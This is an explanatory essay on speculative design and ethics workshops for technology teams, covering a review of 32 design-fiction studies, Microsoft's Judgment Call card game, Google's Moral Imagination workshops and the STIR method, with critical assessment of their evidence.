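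They also sort what people make into four kinds of output. Denise, the invented tenant whose AI agent accepted a rent rise while she slept, could appear in any of them. A storyworld is an imagined setting without a single plot, such as a Britain in 2031 where landlords and tenants leave the bargaining to software. A scenario follows particular people and events within that setting, such as Denise's week. An artefact is an object from the imagined world, like the housing advice leaflet. A concept is an early idea for a product, usually a labelled sketch. In one of the 32 studies, for example, Fiona French and colleagues drew wearable devices that would let animals play chase together.

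### Four typical processes

By looking at which stages each study used, Mauri and colleagues found four common processes.

| Process | Who makes the future | What participants mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-led exploration | Researchers, after studying the subject | Respond to the finished work |
| Reflection-driven iteration | Participants, usually in two rounds | Nearly everything, with researchers as facilitators |
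| Collaborative generation | Researchers start and participants continue | Develop the researchers' idea or make their own |
| Researcher-led | Researchers, with no exploration stage | Respond to the finished work |

*Letters from the Future* (Luria and Candy, 2022) is a researcher-led exploration of social agents, meaning robots and software that interact with people socially. Luria and Candy interviewed a robotics academic, a designer and an artist about the futures they wanted, feared and expected, then turned each interview into a letter.

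In one letter, a school principal encloses a report card written by an AI tutor and complains that the recipient's child tried to cheat the algorithm. In another, a company called Veritas reviews how well the recipient has lived up to their values that year and includes a form for updating them. In the third, an underground group offers a kind of digital guard dog to protect the home from surveillance. Luria and Candy had first tried to build working agents, but worried that people would focus on details such as the agent's voice.

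They posted the letters, each including the recipient's surname, to 15 researchers who study robots and agents, among them eight doctoral students and three professors. The recipients' answers to online questionnaires raised three issues: whether data privacy is a matter for robotics researchers, whether agents should make social assessments of people, and whether policymakers should be involved. One person wrote that robotics had not come to mind while reading, but that the letter now seemed highly relevant to it. Another felt encouraged to think about what happens to people's data while nobody is using the robot. These two remarks are better evidence of a new concern than most studies in this field offer, and they come from people who design such systems or advise those who do.

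*Ethics by design* (Craigon, Sacks and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of reflection-driven iteration. A working group of researchers from fields including food systems, computing, chemistry and ethics imagined an AI system that tracks allergens by pooling data from across the food supply chain. They wrote about this imagined world separately, then combined their ideas. In pairs, they built four of the seven artefacts they had thought of: minutes of a council meeting, a phone app called ALLERT, a three-minute documentary about a false alarm, and food packaging with a live screen.

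Outsiders then discussed the artefacts online, using a deck of cards about ethics. They chose cards for benefits, such as physical safety, and for harms, such as a producer being unfairly blamed for someone else's error. They listed power imbalance as both, because open data might help small producers challenge large ones or entrench the large ones further. The packaging was meant to protect people with allergies, but participants immediately worried about the electricity and waste from putting a screen on every packet.

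In *AI Consent Futures*, Wilcox and Brewer (2023) used collaborative generation to ask clinicians about recording patients' voices during consultations so that AI could help with medical notes. Wilcox managed a group in Google's responsible AI division. The clinicians were introduced to a fictional AI assistant and used templates to develop their own ideas from it. One output was a fictional consent form. The clinicians talked about benefits as well as harms. Software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes has since become an ordinary product, so a similar study today could ask clinicians about their own experience.

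The plain researcher-led process is the most traditional. For *Where is Vincent?*, Lee and colleagues (2022) wrote a story about the daily life of an AI chatbot, and groups of participants discussed it. The researchers then drew out the ethical implications of emotions that develop between people and chatbots. They published the study a few months before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer people had a chatbot to compare with Vincent.

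### Objects for risks, stories for values

Mauri and colleagues' main finding is that what a study reported varied with the form of its output. Studies that used artefacts mostly reported specific risks, such as bias, loss of privacy or a lack of accountability. Scenarios were more common in studies that reported wider implications, good and bad, or people's values and the conflicts between them. The few studies that used storyworlds tended to report wider implications.

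Their explanation is that an artefact shows a small part of a future in detail. Someone who picks up Denise's leaflet will notice the £25 fee and the seven-day limit. A story can include her landlord, who may be as baffled as she is, and a sister who can't afford to object. It can also follow them long enough to show a conflict between saving effort and staying in control. Mauri and colleagues borrow Sandjar Kozubaev and colleagues' idea that some forms "close down" thinking about the future and others "open it up". They describe these links as tendencies, not rules.

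The explanation is plausible, but the 32 papers would also fit others. A researcher who already suspects that smart cameras invade privacy may build a fictional camera to make the point, then report a privacy risk, in which case her suspicion would have produced both the artefact and the finding. Mauri and colleagues coded published papers rather than giving similar groups either an object or a story about the same technology, so they can only say that forms and findings occurred together.

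The allergen study suggests that the questions people are asked matter at least as much as the form. The outsiders examined four artefacts and named both benefits and harms, as the cards asked, although on this account the artefacts should have led them towards risks. The review uses the study as an example of wider implications. If the cards had asked only about harms, the outsiders would probably have listed risks for the same packaging and app.

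The categories are also loose. Mauri and colleagues took the words "risks", "implications" and "values" from the studies, so part of the pattern may reflect how researchers describe their results. They list the letters under risks, although Luria and Candy report that roboticists disagreed on some questions, which sounds at least as much like a conflict of values. They also classify three studies inconsistently. Judgment Call, for instance, appears under values in one passage and under implications in another. These studies may have produced both kinds of result, but the passage that defines values cites only four studies, so moving even one makes a difference.

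Mauri and colleagues found no notable link between form and outcome in the collaborative studies. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of scenario methods across computing, describes early identification of risks and benefits as one purpose of scenarios. People don't generally regard scenarios as a poor way to find risks.

### Who names the problem

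Mauri and colleagues also found that the person who created an imagined future usually named the ethical issues. Participants who wrote or built one tended to state the issues during the session, so researchers did not have to extract them from transcripts. They think that creating a future prompts people to reflect on the technology, although the study they cite for this was about dental students.

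The link may also follow from how researchers plan their sessions, since a researcher who lets participants do the making will usually let them lead the discussion too. Participants who name the issues themselves don't necessarily notice more of them, because a researcher reading the transcript might find a problem that nobody had put into words. But a company probably benefits when its engineers name the issues, because they are more likely to remember a concern they wrote down than one a researcher attributed to them in a paper.

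Craigon and colleagues deliberately built some of their concerns into the artefacts, so outsiders who raised those concerns were partly finding what the group had put there. The worry about electricity and waste is better evidence that artefacts can teach people something, because the group had not expected it.

### The studies that are missing

Mauri and colleagues describe their cases as activities that have "already proven successful in sparking ethical discussions". Workshops that produce little discussion are seldom written up as papers, and those that are might never be cited, in which case the citation filter would remove them.

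Reviewers can't tell which form works more often unless journals also publish the failures. Suppose 40 teams make objects and ten of them find a serious risk, while 12 teams write stories and six find one. If journals publish only the successes, a reviewer will count ten objects and six stories and conclude that objects are better at revealing risks, even though the stories worked half the time and the objects a quarter of the time.

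Work inside companies is mostly missing too. Mauri and colleagues used only published case studies and acknowledge that unpublished projects, or interviews with the researchers, might have shown more. Many of the papers described their process only briefly. The review cites only two examples of studies with participants from industry, Judgment Call and a Korean robotics project.

The robotics project also shows what the coding leaves out. In *Ethical Design of a Robot Platform for Disabled Employees*, Colombino, Gallo and colleagues (2021) at Naver Labs, the research arm of a Korean internet company, wanted to design a robot for a business that employs more than 200 people with developmental disabilities. They gave two of the business's managers, and two designers and four engineers from Naver Labs, short stories of under 80 words each about a future in which these employees work with robots.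 In one story, employees say they would rather have robots than humans as managers.

One engineer warned that employees might see surveillance robots as enemies, and also suggested that a robot could take stars away from people who ignored its instructions. Participants admitted they had not thought about the privacy of the data robots collect. The researchers then proposed a robot that would carry water for employees who look after office plants. It would follow the employee instead of leading, it would not look human, and a manager could track it only while it was doing tasks on its own.

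Mauri and colleagues classify this study under values, which is accurate but omits the most interesting part, that a proposed service followed. The stories may have contributed little to it, because the researchers had already written that robots should respect the employees' role after three days of observation at the business, before anyone read a story. The disabled employees did not take part in the story sessions because their managers were reluctant, and nobody had built the service when the paper appeared. Even so, a reader would learn more about whether speculation affects design from this project's design notes than from its classification.

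Mauri and colleagues recorded the kind of reflection but no later decisions, so their evidence shows only that people named concerns. It doesn't establish that those concerns were new, because Mauri and colleagues did not code whether participants arrived with them.

### Planning a session

Mauri and colleagues suggest that planners begin with the kind of ethical issue they want to find, the form they have the skills and time to make, or how much they want participants to do. Suppose a team is designing an AI agent that books travel. If the team needs a list of things that could go wrong, it could write the email a customer receives after the agent books the wrong city. If the team is still wondering whether an agent should spend people's money at all, a story that follows several customers for a month would probably be more useful. Neither takes long to write, so an unsure team could try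 both and see which gives it more useful material.

The form need not be expensive to be convincing. One of the robotics researchers said at least two of the three paper letters had completely fooled them for several minutes. But another, reading the letter from Veritas, couldn't understand why they would have signed up for such a service. Luria and Candy concluded that people may find it too hard to imagine making a choice they wouldn't make today. A planner could avoid this problem by writing about somebody else or choosing a service the participants already use.

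Before the session, the makers should write down the concerns they built into the object or story, so nobody later mistakes them for findings. They should also ask participants what worries them about the product before showing them anything. Asking about benefits as well as harms during the discussion is worthwhile, since the cards in the allergen study drew out both.

None of the five stages includes a decision, so a product team has to add one. It could use the last half hour to choose one concern, agree on what to change, and write down who will do it and by when.

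## Judgment Call, Microsoft's card game

Judgment Call is a card game for teams that build technology, with time set aside to decide what to change. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) combines value sensitive design with design fiction to help people notice ethical concerns about a technology. The game takes the practice of listing everyone a product affects from value sensitive design. The fiction is a customer review that a player writes in the voice of someone on that list, often before the product has any customers.

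The head of Microsoft's ethics and society team released Judgment Call to the public in *Responsible innovation*, along with two other exercises. In Harms Modeling, a team rates possible harms by factors such as severity and likelihood. In Community Jury, people a product will affect spend at least 90 minutes with the people making it. The post recommends Judgment Call as a way to practice moral imagination and warns that it doesn't replace research with users.

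### The rules

Versions of the game differ slightly. The fullest rules are in IoF2020's *Game Rules*, written for Review Break, a European smart-farming project's adaptation. Review Break is for three to eight players and lasts 60 to 90 minutes. In the original game, according to *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), one player acts as facilitator and each of the four main stages lasts ten to fifteen minutes.

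1. The team chooses a product, preferably its own.
2. Players list the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with the product, indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it, and excluded stakeholders can't use it, for instance because of a disability.
3. Each player draws a stakeholder card, an ethical principle and a rating from one to five stars. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, a short guide to the method, adds a wild card that leads to one more draw.
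4. Each player writes a review as that stakeholder, with that rating and that principle in mind. Review Break players write two or three each, of at least four lines.
5. Someone collects the reviews, shuffles them and deals them out again, and the players read them aloud.
6. The team discusses which concerns would have the most impact and which keep coming up. Players then propose solutions and settle on the best one.

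The rating card keeps players from all writing complaints. For example, a player who draws a hacker and five stars has to write a review as a hacker who is delighted to have found a way into the system.

The principle cards use Microsoft's own principles: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. The farming project adapted the value cards to add sustainability and social desirability, and other teams could change the cards just as easily.

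### A round about a surgery's telephone

Suppose a team is building a voice agent that answers the phone at a doctors' surgery. It asks callers what is wrong, then books an appointment, passes the call to a receptionist or tells the caller to go to hospital. The team lists patients and receptionists as direct stakeholders and the local hospital as an indirect one. The designer adds people whose speech the software can't recognize as excluded stakeholders.

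The engineer draws the receptionist, accountability and two stars. She writes:

> The system takes the easy calls, which were the ones I liked. On Tuesday it offered a man with chest pain an appointment on Thursday. He came in to ask who had decided that, and I said the system had. When he asked how to complain, I gave him the phone number, which the system also answers.

The designer draws a man whose speech has not recovered from a stroke, inclusion and four stars. He has just listed this man as someone who can't use the product, so a good review takes some thought:

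> When I ring people they finish my sentences or hang up. This thing waits. It took eleven minutes and never sighed. I took off a star because when I said I couldn't feel my hand, it wrote down that I couldn't find my hand and booked me in with the nurse next week.

The receptionist's review raises the question of who is responsible for the agent's judgement about urgency, and whether a caller can reach a person without going through the agent. The surgery would also need a record of what the caller said and why the agent chose Thursday. The second review suggests that the agent should read a symptom back to the caller before acting on it.

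The four-star review raises the question of how long the agent should wait when a caller goes quiet, which a complaint might have missed. An engineer who wanted to make calls cheaper would shorten the pauses, removing what this man likes best.

In both reviews the agent underestimates an urgent symptom, so the team starts with that problem. The team decides on a rule that is specific enough to test. The agent should send a call straight to a person if the caller mentions chest pain or numbness, or if the software has low confidence that it recognized a symptom correctly.

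However, nobody on the team has spoken to a receptionist. They don't know how often their software mishears people who have had a stroke, and a morning at a surgery might have taught them more than the game did. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe a method that combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The game mostly covers the conceptual part, in which people think about who and what is at stake. The team would still have to collect evidence and build something.

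### What players took from it

Microsoft doesn't name any product that a team changed after playing the game, either in its launch post or on a page for developers, both titled *Responsible innovation*.

Seo and colleagues turned the game into an online discussion and tested it with 45 science and engineering undergraduates at KAIST, a South Korean university. Three AI participants joined each group of three students, and an AI facilitator kept time and summarised. The AI participants and facilitator all ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One AI participant played a social welfare student who spoke up for marginalised people, another a philosophy student concerned with duties, and the third a practical engineer. The groups discussed a contact lens that records what the wearer sees, borrowed from the television series *Black Mirror*.

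The students rated themselves before and after the session on statements about noticing ethical issues and working out the consequences of a design. Relative to the spread of the scores, their ratings rose by 1.43 for awareness and 1.28 for reasoning. Researchers usually call a gain of 0.8 large.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the study had no comparison group and the students were rating themselves for the organisers.

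The interviews are more persuasive. One student, an engineer, said that engineers usually go straight to the problem and the solution, so starting with a list of stakeholders felt new. Another had listed everyone indirectly affected as a stakeholder, and got a clearer idea only when an AI participant suggested a pedestrian in the street. A third named the company's data manager without much thought, but when an AI participant asked what that meant, he explained that a data manager could misuse users' information.

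So at least some players named a concern they had not put into words before. But none of them was building the lens, and in the last case the new thought came from a simple question that anybody could ask without cards.

The students rated their human classmates above all three AI participants, partly because the AI participants agreed with almost everything. One student said that speaking in turn worked well for covering many ideas but made it hard to explore any of them in depth. That could be a problem for a team with one serious dispute to settle.

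The best evidence from inside a company concerns a different deck. *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* (Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues, 2023) describes five workshops with 21 people from teams across a multinational technology corporation. It reports that taking turns reduced differences in power between players, and that participants identified specific ways to improve their practice, which comes close to an intention to act.

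### Other decks

Several other kits have similar aims. Batya Friedman and David Hendry of the University of Washington created the Envisioning Cards, and later mentored Steph Ballard, Judgment Call's lead author, in her graduate work. Each card has a theme, such as time or values, and a short activity for designers. The Tarot Cards of Tech, by the design firm Artefact, are prompts in a more theatrical style. With one of them, a team imagines the worst headline about its product. Consequence Scanning, from the British think tank Doteveryone, doesn't depend on cards. A team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a feature, decides which to encourage and which to reduce, and repeats the exercise during development.

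In all three, people answer as themselves, but in Judgment Call an engineer has to complain as a receptionist, for example. This may make it easier to criticise a colleague's work, because the criticism is attributed to the role on the card. Consequence Scanning has the advantage of being repeated as the product changes, while a single session of Judgment Call covers only the product as it is at the time.

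There are enough such tools that researchers proposed a workshop, *Playing The Ethics Card* (2022), to compare how useful they are in practice. In *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020), researchers tried another set of question cards in five workshops with 20 people from research and commercial settings. Those cards cover risks, safeguards, and obstacles to putting the safeguards in place.

Kits also differ in how players follow up on their ideas. The Review Break rules suggest that players give their reviews to whoever is responsible for the product. In *Let's play Singularity!*, a card game about AI governance from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, one player keeps a list during the game of the actions and who owns them. Judgment Call could easily add this step, and the surgery team would then finish with the engineer's name beside the rule about chest pain.

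### Who is supposed to act

An engineer who is assigned an action still needs permission to carry it out. In mid-2021, before ChatGPT, Richmond Wong, who had co-written a study of speculative design in HCI, worked with two colleagues to search for the toolkits that someone working on AI would be likely to find. They started with 57 and analysed 27, leaving out those meant for classrooms and those that seemed to have little use (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022, *Seeing Like a Toolkit*).

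Wong and colleagues found that the kits' makers described AI ethics as a social problem that needed many kinds of people, but mostly designed technical tasks for individual technical staff. With few exceptions, the makers gave no guidance on how to involve anyone else or deal with power at work. Earlier research had found that pressure to ship quickly discouraged staff from raising ethical concerns. Wong and colleagues recommended that kits support people without technical backgrounds and treat ethics as a matter for collective action.

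Judgment Call avoids some of this criticism. It is a group exercise, and the Review Break rules call for people from sales, finance and human resources alongside engineers. But playing it doesn't give anyone the authority to delay a launch. A stakeholder card for an executive who wants a quick launch would be a modest improvement, because the team would have to discuss that person's reasons as well.

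A kit can also narrow the discussion. In response to evidence that checklists and toolkits can limit criticism to the topics they cover and make wider concerns seem illegitimate, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game intended to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. Microsoft's six principles give the surgery team an obvious place to discuss a caller's privacy, but no obvious place to ask whether the surgery should hire a second receptionist instead. A determined player could raise that question in a review under fairness, but it might sound like a change of subject.

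### What happened to the team that made it

The ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 employees. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, had told the team that the pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". A former employee said product staff used to look at the company's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job had been to show them.

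The team had recently warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text prompts, could imitate living artists and threaten their income. Its proposals included blocking prompts that used artists' names and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

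Platformer doesn't connect the memo with the card game, but the episode shows how little an accurate warning may achieve. The people who had made the game predicted a specific harm and proposed a remedy in writing, yet somebody else decided what to ship.

Microsoft disputed that it was doing less. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams and in a central office, which still existed. Staff inside a product team may well have more influence than seven people outside it, but they are also more exposed to launch deadlines.

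### Whether companies still use such kits

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The nine reviewers, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and that companies increasingly used toolkits, guidelines, documentation and policies. But staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often didn't fit the product or stage of work.

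The toolkits they describe are mainly software, so the finding doesn't show whether anyone uses card games like Judgment Call. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two included controlled experiments, so the evidence also shows more about what people report than about what the toolkits cause. Deng and colleagues want researchers to follow such tools for longer inside real organisations, which would be needed to find out whether a review written during a game ever affected a product.

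Judgment Call is still easy to find, for example in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but there seems to be no published count of the product teams that have played it, at Microsoft or elsewhere. Researchers are still making new cards, such as the Value-Harm Cards in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026).

Ballard is now a director of responsible AI at Microsoft, where she tracks new regulations and gives guidance to engineering teams, according to UW Information School's *Impact awards honor 2 alumni working on frontiers of AI* (2026). She told Lyke (2026), in *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety*, that value sensitive design had taught her to translate between technology and policy. The profile doesn't mention the game, but it describes her as helping to set baseline security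 requirements for the teams that build AI. Such requirements also apply to teams that would never have volunteered to play a card game.

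## Google's Moral Imagination workshops, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025, Google's Moral Imagination program ran more than 70 ethics workshops for about 1,000 people, only for teams that asked for one. The request often came from a team's lead or product manager, and facilitators then spent a day or two with the team. Microsoft has published no comparable record for Judgment Call.

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) explains how the workshops ran and why some went badly. All seven researchers, including Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, worked at Google for at least part of the project. They drew on the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, who argued that people in companies often go wrong without breaking any rule, because a narrow view of a problem hides some of the people and options involved. They define moral imagination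 as the ability to notice that one's own view of a decision is limited, and to imagine other views that reveal new options or considerations.

The program's founders wanted engineers to treat ethics as part of their job. Lange, Keeling and colleagues explained in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) why they worked with whole teams. Technology changes faster than the law, so companies face ethical decisions that no rule settles. At Google, fairly independent teams make many of these decisions before a manager sees them. Review boards mostly look at projects late, and someone who has taken an ethics course still has to persuade colleagues who haven't. These are good reasons to work with teams early, but they don't explain why the workshops should use stories.

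### A workshop from start to finish

Facilitators normally write a scenario for each team about its own technology. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes one about an invented technology, with instructions for running it. To follow it through a whole workshop, suppose that twelve people are making cloud-seeding software that tells pilots which clouds to treat so that more rain falls on the farms that pay for the service.

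Before the workshop, a facilitator talks to the person who asked for it. She has to learn enough about the product to write a believable scenario, and enough about the team to guess who will dominate the discussion. She also has to show that she understands the technology, agree on what the workshop is for, and check that the rest of the team wants the workshop. In this case she learns that the software forecasts rain only over customers' farms, that a trial starts in the spring, and that the chief scientist usually speaks first.

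The workshop has three phases: Reflect, Articulate and Action. In the Reflect phase, team members first say what they value in their work. The cloud-seeding team chooses accuracy and helping farmers through droughts. Then the facilitator reads aloud a technomoral scenario, a story that imagines a technology some years in the future and shows the moral problems that arise. Keeling and colleagues trace the idea to a 2009 study by Tsjalling Swierstra and two colleagues about an obesity pill. At Google, the stories usually looked five or ten years ahead and stopped at a cliffhanger.

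The published scenario, "Intentional Rain", takes place in 2034. A Dublin company working with the United Nations can move clouds by changing the air pressure, and uses machine learning to choose where. It sends rain from the Iberian Peninsula to a continent suffering from drought and celebrates. Six weeks later, heavy rain has washed away topsoil in Dryland, a country the company meant to help. An area to the southeast is getting much less rain, and farmers in neighbouring Beeland are losing their honeybees. The company can't tell why because it doesn't understand the weather or its own model well enough. The story ends when Beeland's president announces that the country does not consent.

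Participants then prepare for a mock public hearing. They speak as Beeland's farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or the United Nations. One of the cloud-seeding engineers becomes a Beeland farmer and opens the hearing:

> You promised the region rain, and some of us were pleased. Now our neighbours' soil is in the river and our bees are gone. Your engineers tell us the model is still learning. We would like to know what it has learned so far, and whether it could learn it somewhere else.

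None of the five roles represents the farmers of Dryland, who lost their topsoil, or the people of the Iberian Peninsula, who lost a cloud. Keeling and colleagues suggest asking afterwards whether other people would have raised different points, which would give the team a good opportunity to notice the omission. Their own software also ignores everyone except those who receive the rain.

In the Articulate phase, the facilitator asks which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what responsibilities the team has, and what it is unsure about. She offers words such as "fairness" and "autonomy" to people who would otherwise say "side effects". In 2023, Lange and colleagues described engineering culture as mostly concerned with outcomes, so facilitators also introduced other ways of reasoning. Someone who compares total harvests might accept Beeland's losses if Dryland gained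 more, while a person who starts from rights would ask whether anyone may change a country's weather without its agreement.

As with the allergen artefacts, the participants raised only some of these concerns themselves. In the story, Beeland's president raises the issue of consent, but nobody asks where the cloud came from.

The Action phase ends with Responsibility Objectives, which are written commitments to investigate something, change a design or hold a review. The team adds them to documents it already uses, such as its OKRs (objectives and key results, which are goals with measurable targets) or the product requirements document, which sets out what the product must do. A good objective would commit the chief scientist to extending the rain forecast to the districts downwind by the end of March, while "Consider neighbouring communities" would be a poor one. The requirements document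 could add that the software must not recommend a flight if it expects those districts to lose more than 5% of their rain.

### How the researchers studied the workshops

Lange and colleagues studied the workshops using slides, scenarios, draft objectives, and the notes facilitators made before, during and after sessions. Lange also observed ten workshops without taking part, and interviewed facilitators and some participants. The study did not include an experiment.

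The researchers closely analysed a varied group of workshops with good records, looking for incidents in which people took up an ethical question, resisted it or passed it to somebody else. They then checked the other workshops for the same patterns and for exceptions. This is a sensible way to find out how workshops go wrong, but not how often, since some kinds of workshop may leave better records than others.

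They also sorted the incidents under five headings they had chosen in advance, so the study was more likely to add detail to those headings than to replace them. The headings are the five dimensions of what Lange and colleagues call epistemic trust, meaning how far people think a workshop, its facilitators and its content deserve to be taken seriously. In their model, a well-designed workshop earns trust, people who trust it take part properly, and taking part leads to better reasoning and follow-through.

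### Twenty-four ways to fail

Twenty of the 24 failures belong to one dimension each, and the other four arise when two dimensions pull against each other.

| Dimension | What participants need to find | How a workshop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion concerns decisions they make | Outsiders seem to impose it; ideas stay abstract; the scenario doesn't fit; people drift into talking about their private values |
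| Inclusivity | Junior people and dissenters can speak | Senior people dominate; the team agrees too soon; people resist role-play |
| Agency | The thinking and the responsibility are theirs | They only listen; they pass responsibility on; the material is too simple or too hard; facilitators are too rigid; facilitators are too loose |
| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | Facilitators get the technology wrong; one side's jargon takes over; facilitators seem naive about business; a challenge feels like an attack |
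| Alignment | Ethics helps with their work | Ethics looks like an obstacle; deadlines win; facilitators and team want different things; the results never reach the project |
| Conflicts between dimensions | | Technically fluent facilitators accept the team's assumptions; rules that give everyone a turn feel forced; ethics comes to serve only management's aims; expert facilitators silence participants |

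Scenarios often failed because they were set too far in the future. A distant setting leaves room for bigger social changes, but participants may no longer recognise their own product or see how the story relates to this week's decisions. Facilitators told Lange that fitting the scenario to the team mattered most to a workshop's success. "Intentional Rain" might work well for the cloud-seeding team but badly for people who maintain a spam filter. Someone therefore has to write a new story for nearly every team, which would make the method expensive to offer to a whole company.

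Senior engineers were the most likely to find role-play silly, and junior staff were uncomfortable taking on another role in front of colleagues. One willing participant was usually enough to get the others to join in. Facilitators learned to explain beforehand why the exercise was useful, and to present it as a way of finding problems rather than as theatre.

Some participants willingly discussed an ethical problem but then passed responsibility for it to someone else. Facilitators' notes record phrases such as "legal would need to weigh in". Others pointed to managers, or to users who had accepted the terms. Lange and colleagues count this as a failure, but sometimes the engineer is right to defer. Nobody on the cloud-seeding team can decide whether one country may take another's rain, and it would be worrying if they tried. Facilitators responded by bringing people back to what the team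 could control. For example, the team could forecast rainfall downwind and give the figures to whoever does decide.

A single mistake by a facilitator could make participants disengage, and not every workshop recovered. In a workshop on a complex networked system, the lead facilitator misdescribed how the system worked, and several engineers visibly withdrew. A colleague who knew the field better admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still applied. The engineers then rejoined the discussion and found risks specific to their system.

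In another workshop, a senior manager spoke early, used the project's ethics to justify decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone else was supposed to be reflecting alone. The facilitators asked for written answers before the next discussion and invited junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, those engineers were raising concerns that contradicted him. But in some workshops, asking quiet people to speak produced only short, reluctant answers.

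Facilitators also noticed that non-technical staff, such as designers and user researchers, sometimes struggled to be heard. Research on user experience (UX) professionals, who design how people use a product, addresses job role more directly.

Teams under pressure from an approaching launch tended to postpone their workshops just when an ethical discussion could have been most useful. Lange and colleagues recommend workshops of 8 to 16 people, because participation and commitments were weaker in groups of 20 or more.

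They derived nine design principles from these failures. Facilitators should fit the content to the project, present the workshop as a shared inquiry, and know both ethics and the technology, working in pairs if necessary. They should give everyone a chance to speak, leave the thinking and responsibility with the team, and challenge people in a friendly way. They should also be open about their own goals, add the results to the team's existing documents, and explain the purpose of exercises such as asking engineers to play farmers.

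Most of these principles would improve any workshop, and experienced facilitators may already know them. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether following the principles prevents the failures. They also warn that their findings from volunteers may not apply to compulsory workshops.

### What happened to the objectives

The most important difference between workshops was whether teams ended by putting specific Responsibility Objectives into their OKRs or product requirements. When they did, facilitators found signs that they were still paying attention to the objectives in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little visible effect afterward.

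This is encouraging, but there are other explanations. A team that agrees to put an ethical objective beside its sales targets was probably more committed to begin with. Teams also review their planning documents regularly, so anything in them will come up again, whether or not anybody acts on it. Facilitators can also find evidence of a workshop's influence more easily if the team has written something down. Lange and colleagues do not report how many teams did this or how many objectives they met.

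The evidence shows written intentions and, in some teams, a change to a project's planning documents, which is a real but small project decision. Lange and colleagues don't describe a product that Google built differently because of a workshop.

One workshop produced a more specific decision, but the scenario may deserve little credit for it. A product team was in the middle of a major change to its technology and found the planned exercises irrelevant, so the facilitators stopped and asked which technical problem worried the team most. This question brought out a conflict between fairness and the need to serve more users, which the team had been avoiding. The team then revised its objectives for the next development cycle.

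Written objectives can also become obsolete. Soon after one workshop on a product for businesses, Google reorganised and changed the project's scope, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. The team had also made a company-wide presentation and an internal website. The presentation interested neighbouring teams, and people continued to discuss the product's ethics on the website. Planning documents may therefore be the best place for a commitment while a project is stable, but a commitment recorded only there may be lost when the project changes.

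Lange and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. The teams chose to take part, and all of them worked for one company. The researchers followed up with teams where they could, but not systematically. Some of the researchers had created the program and run the workshops, and three of the seven still work for Google or Google DeepMind and own shares in its parent company, Alphabet. In 2023, Lange and colleagues wrote that they were developing empirical research to measure how well the workshops changed ethical culture. The 2026 account reports no formal evaluation of outcomes, which is disappointing after more than 70 workshops.

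Lange and colleagues' explanation in terms of trust is also hard to test as it stands. They argue that trust leads teams to follow through, but they also list follow-up actions among the signs of trust. Whether a team counted as trusting would therefore depend on whether it met its objectives, whatever it thought of the workshop. Measuring trust with a short questionnaire at the end of the day, before anyone knew which objectives the team would meet, would avoid this problem.

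Lange and colleagues claim that trust within a team is necessary for responsible innovation, though not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, since no workshop can remove a conflict between what makes money and what is good for society. But it is doubtful that trust is necessary, because a law or an instruction from an executive could change a product even if every engineer distrusted the ethics staff. Trust is more plausibly necessary for voluntary workshops, where nobody has to do anything afterwards.

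It can also make a workshop too comfortable. Lange and colleagues worry that ethics might come to mean whatever is good for the product, and that turning a moral commitment into a routine deliverable can weaken it. The method includes asking whether a team should pursue a project at all, but none of the five workshops that Lange and colleagues describe in detail ended with a team abandoning its project. That may be because the projects were fine, but a team would also find it awkward to list "do not build this" among its quarterly objectives.

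The five workshops also provide little evidence about AI. Four teams worked on computing infrastructure, a networked system, an architectural change and a feature for businesses, and the fifth description covers how a team made decisions. The lessons about seniority and deadlines probably apply to AI teams, but the study doesn't compare AI teams with others.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

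Researchers have better records of changed behaviour from Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a slower method that uses no fiction. It places a social scientist or philosopher in a laboratory for about 12 weeks. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed STIR during a 33-month study. He called the work between funding a technology and using it the "midstream", and wanted to help researchers think about society while they were still making technical choices.

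Each week, the visitor and a researcher discuss a real decision. They go through the opportunity (what the researcher has to decide), the considerations that matter, the alternatives and the likely outcomes. The visitor asks questions and tries not to recommend values. Fisher's framework has three stages. In de facto modulation, social factors influence the work without the researcher noticing. The modulation becomes reflexive when she notices them, and deliberate if she then changes what she does.

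In the project's early years, ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports that scientists often began by denying that they made decisions. One laboratory director told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here." A study participant later finished an exercise by saying, "I guess this really is a decision!" Some researchers had also feared that visitors were there to enforce ethics, much as Google engineers asked whether facilitators would block their work.

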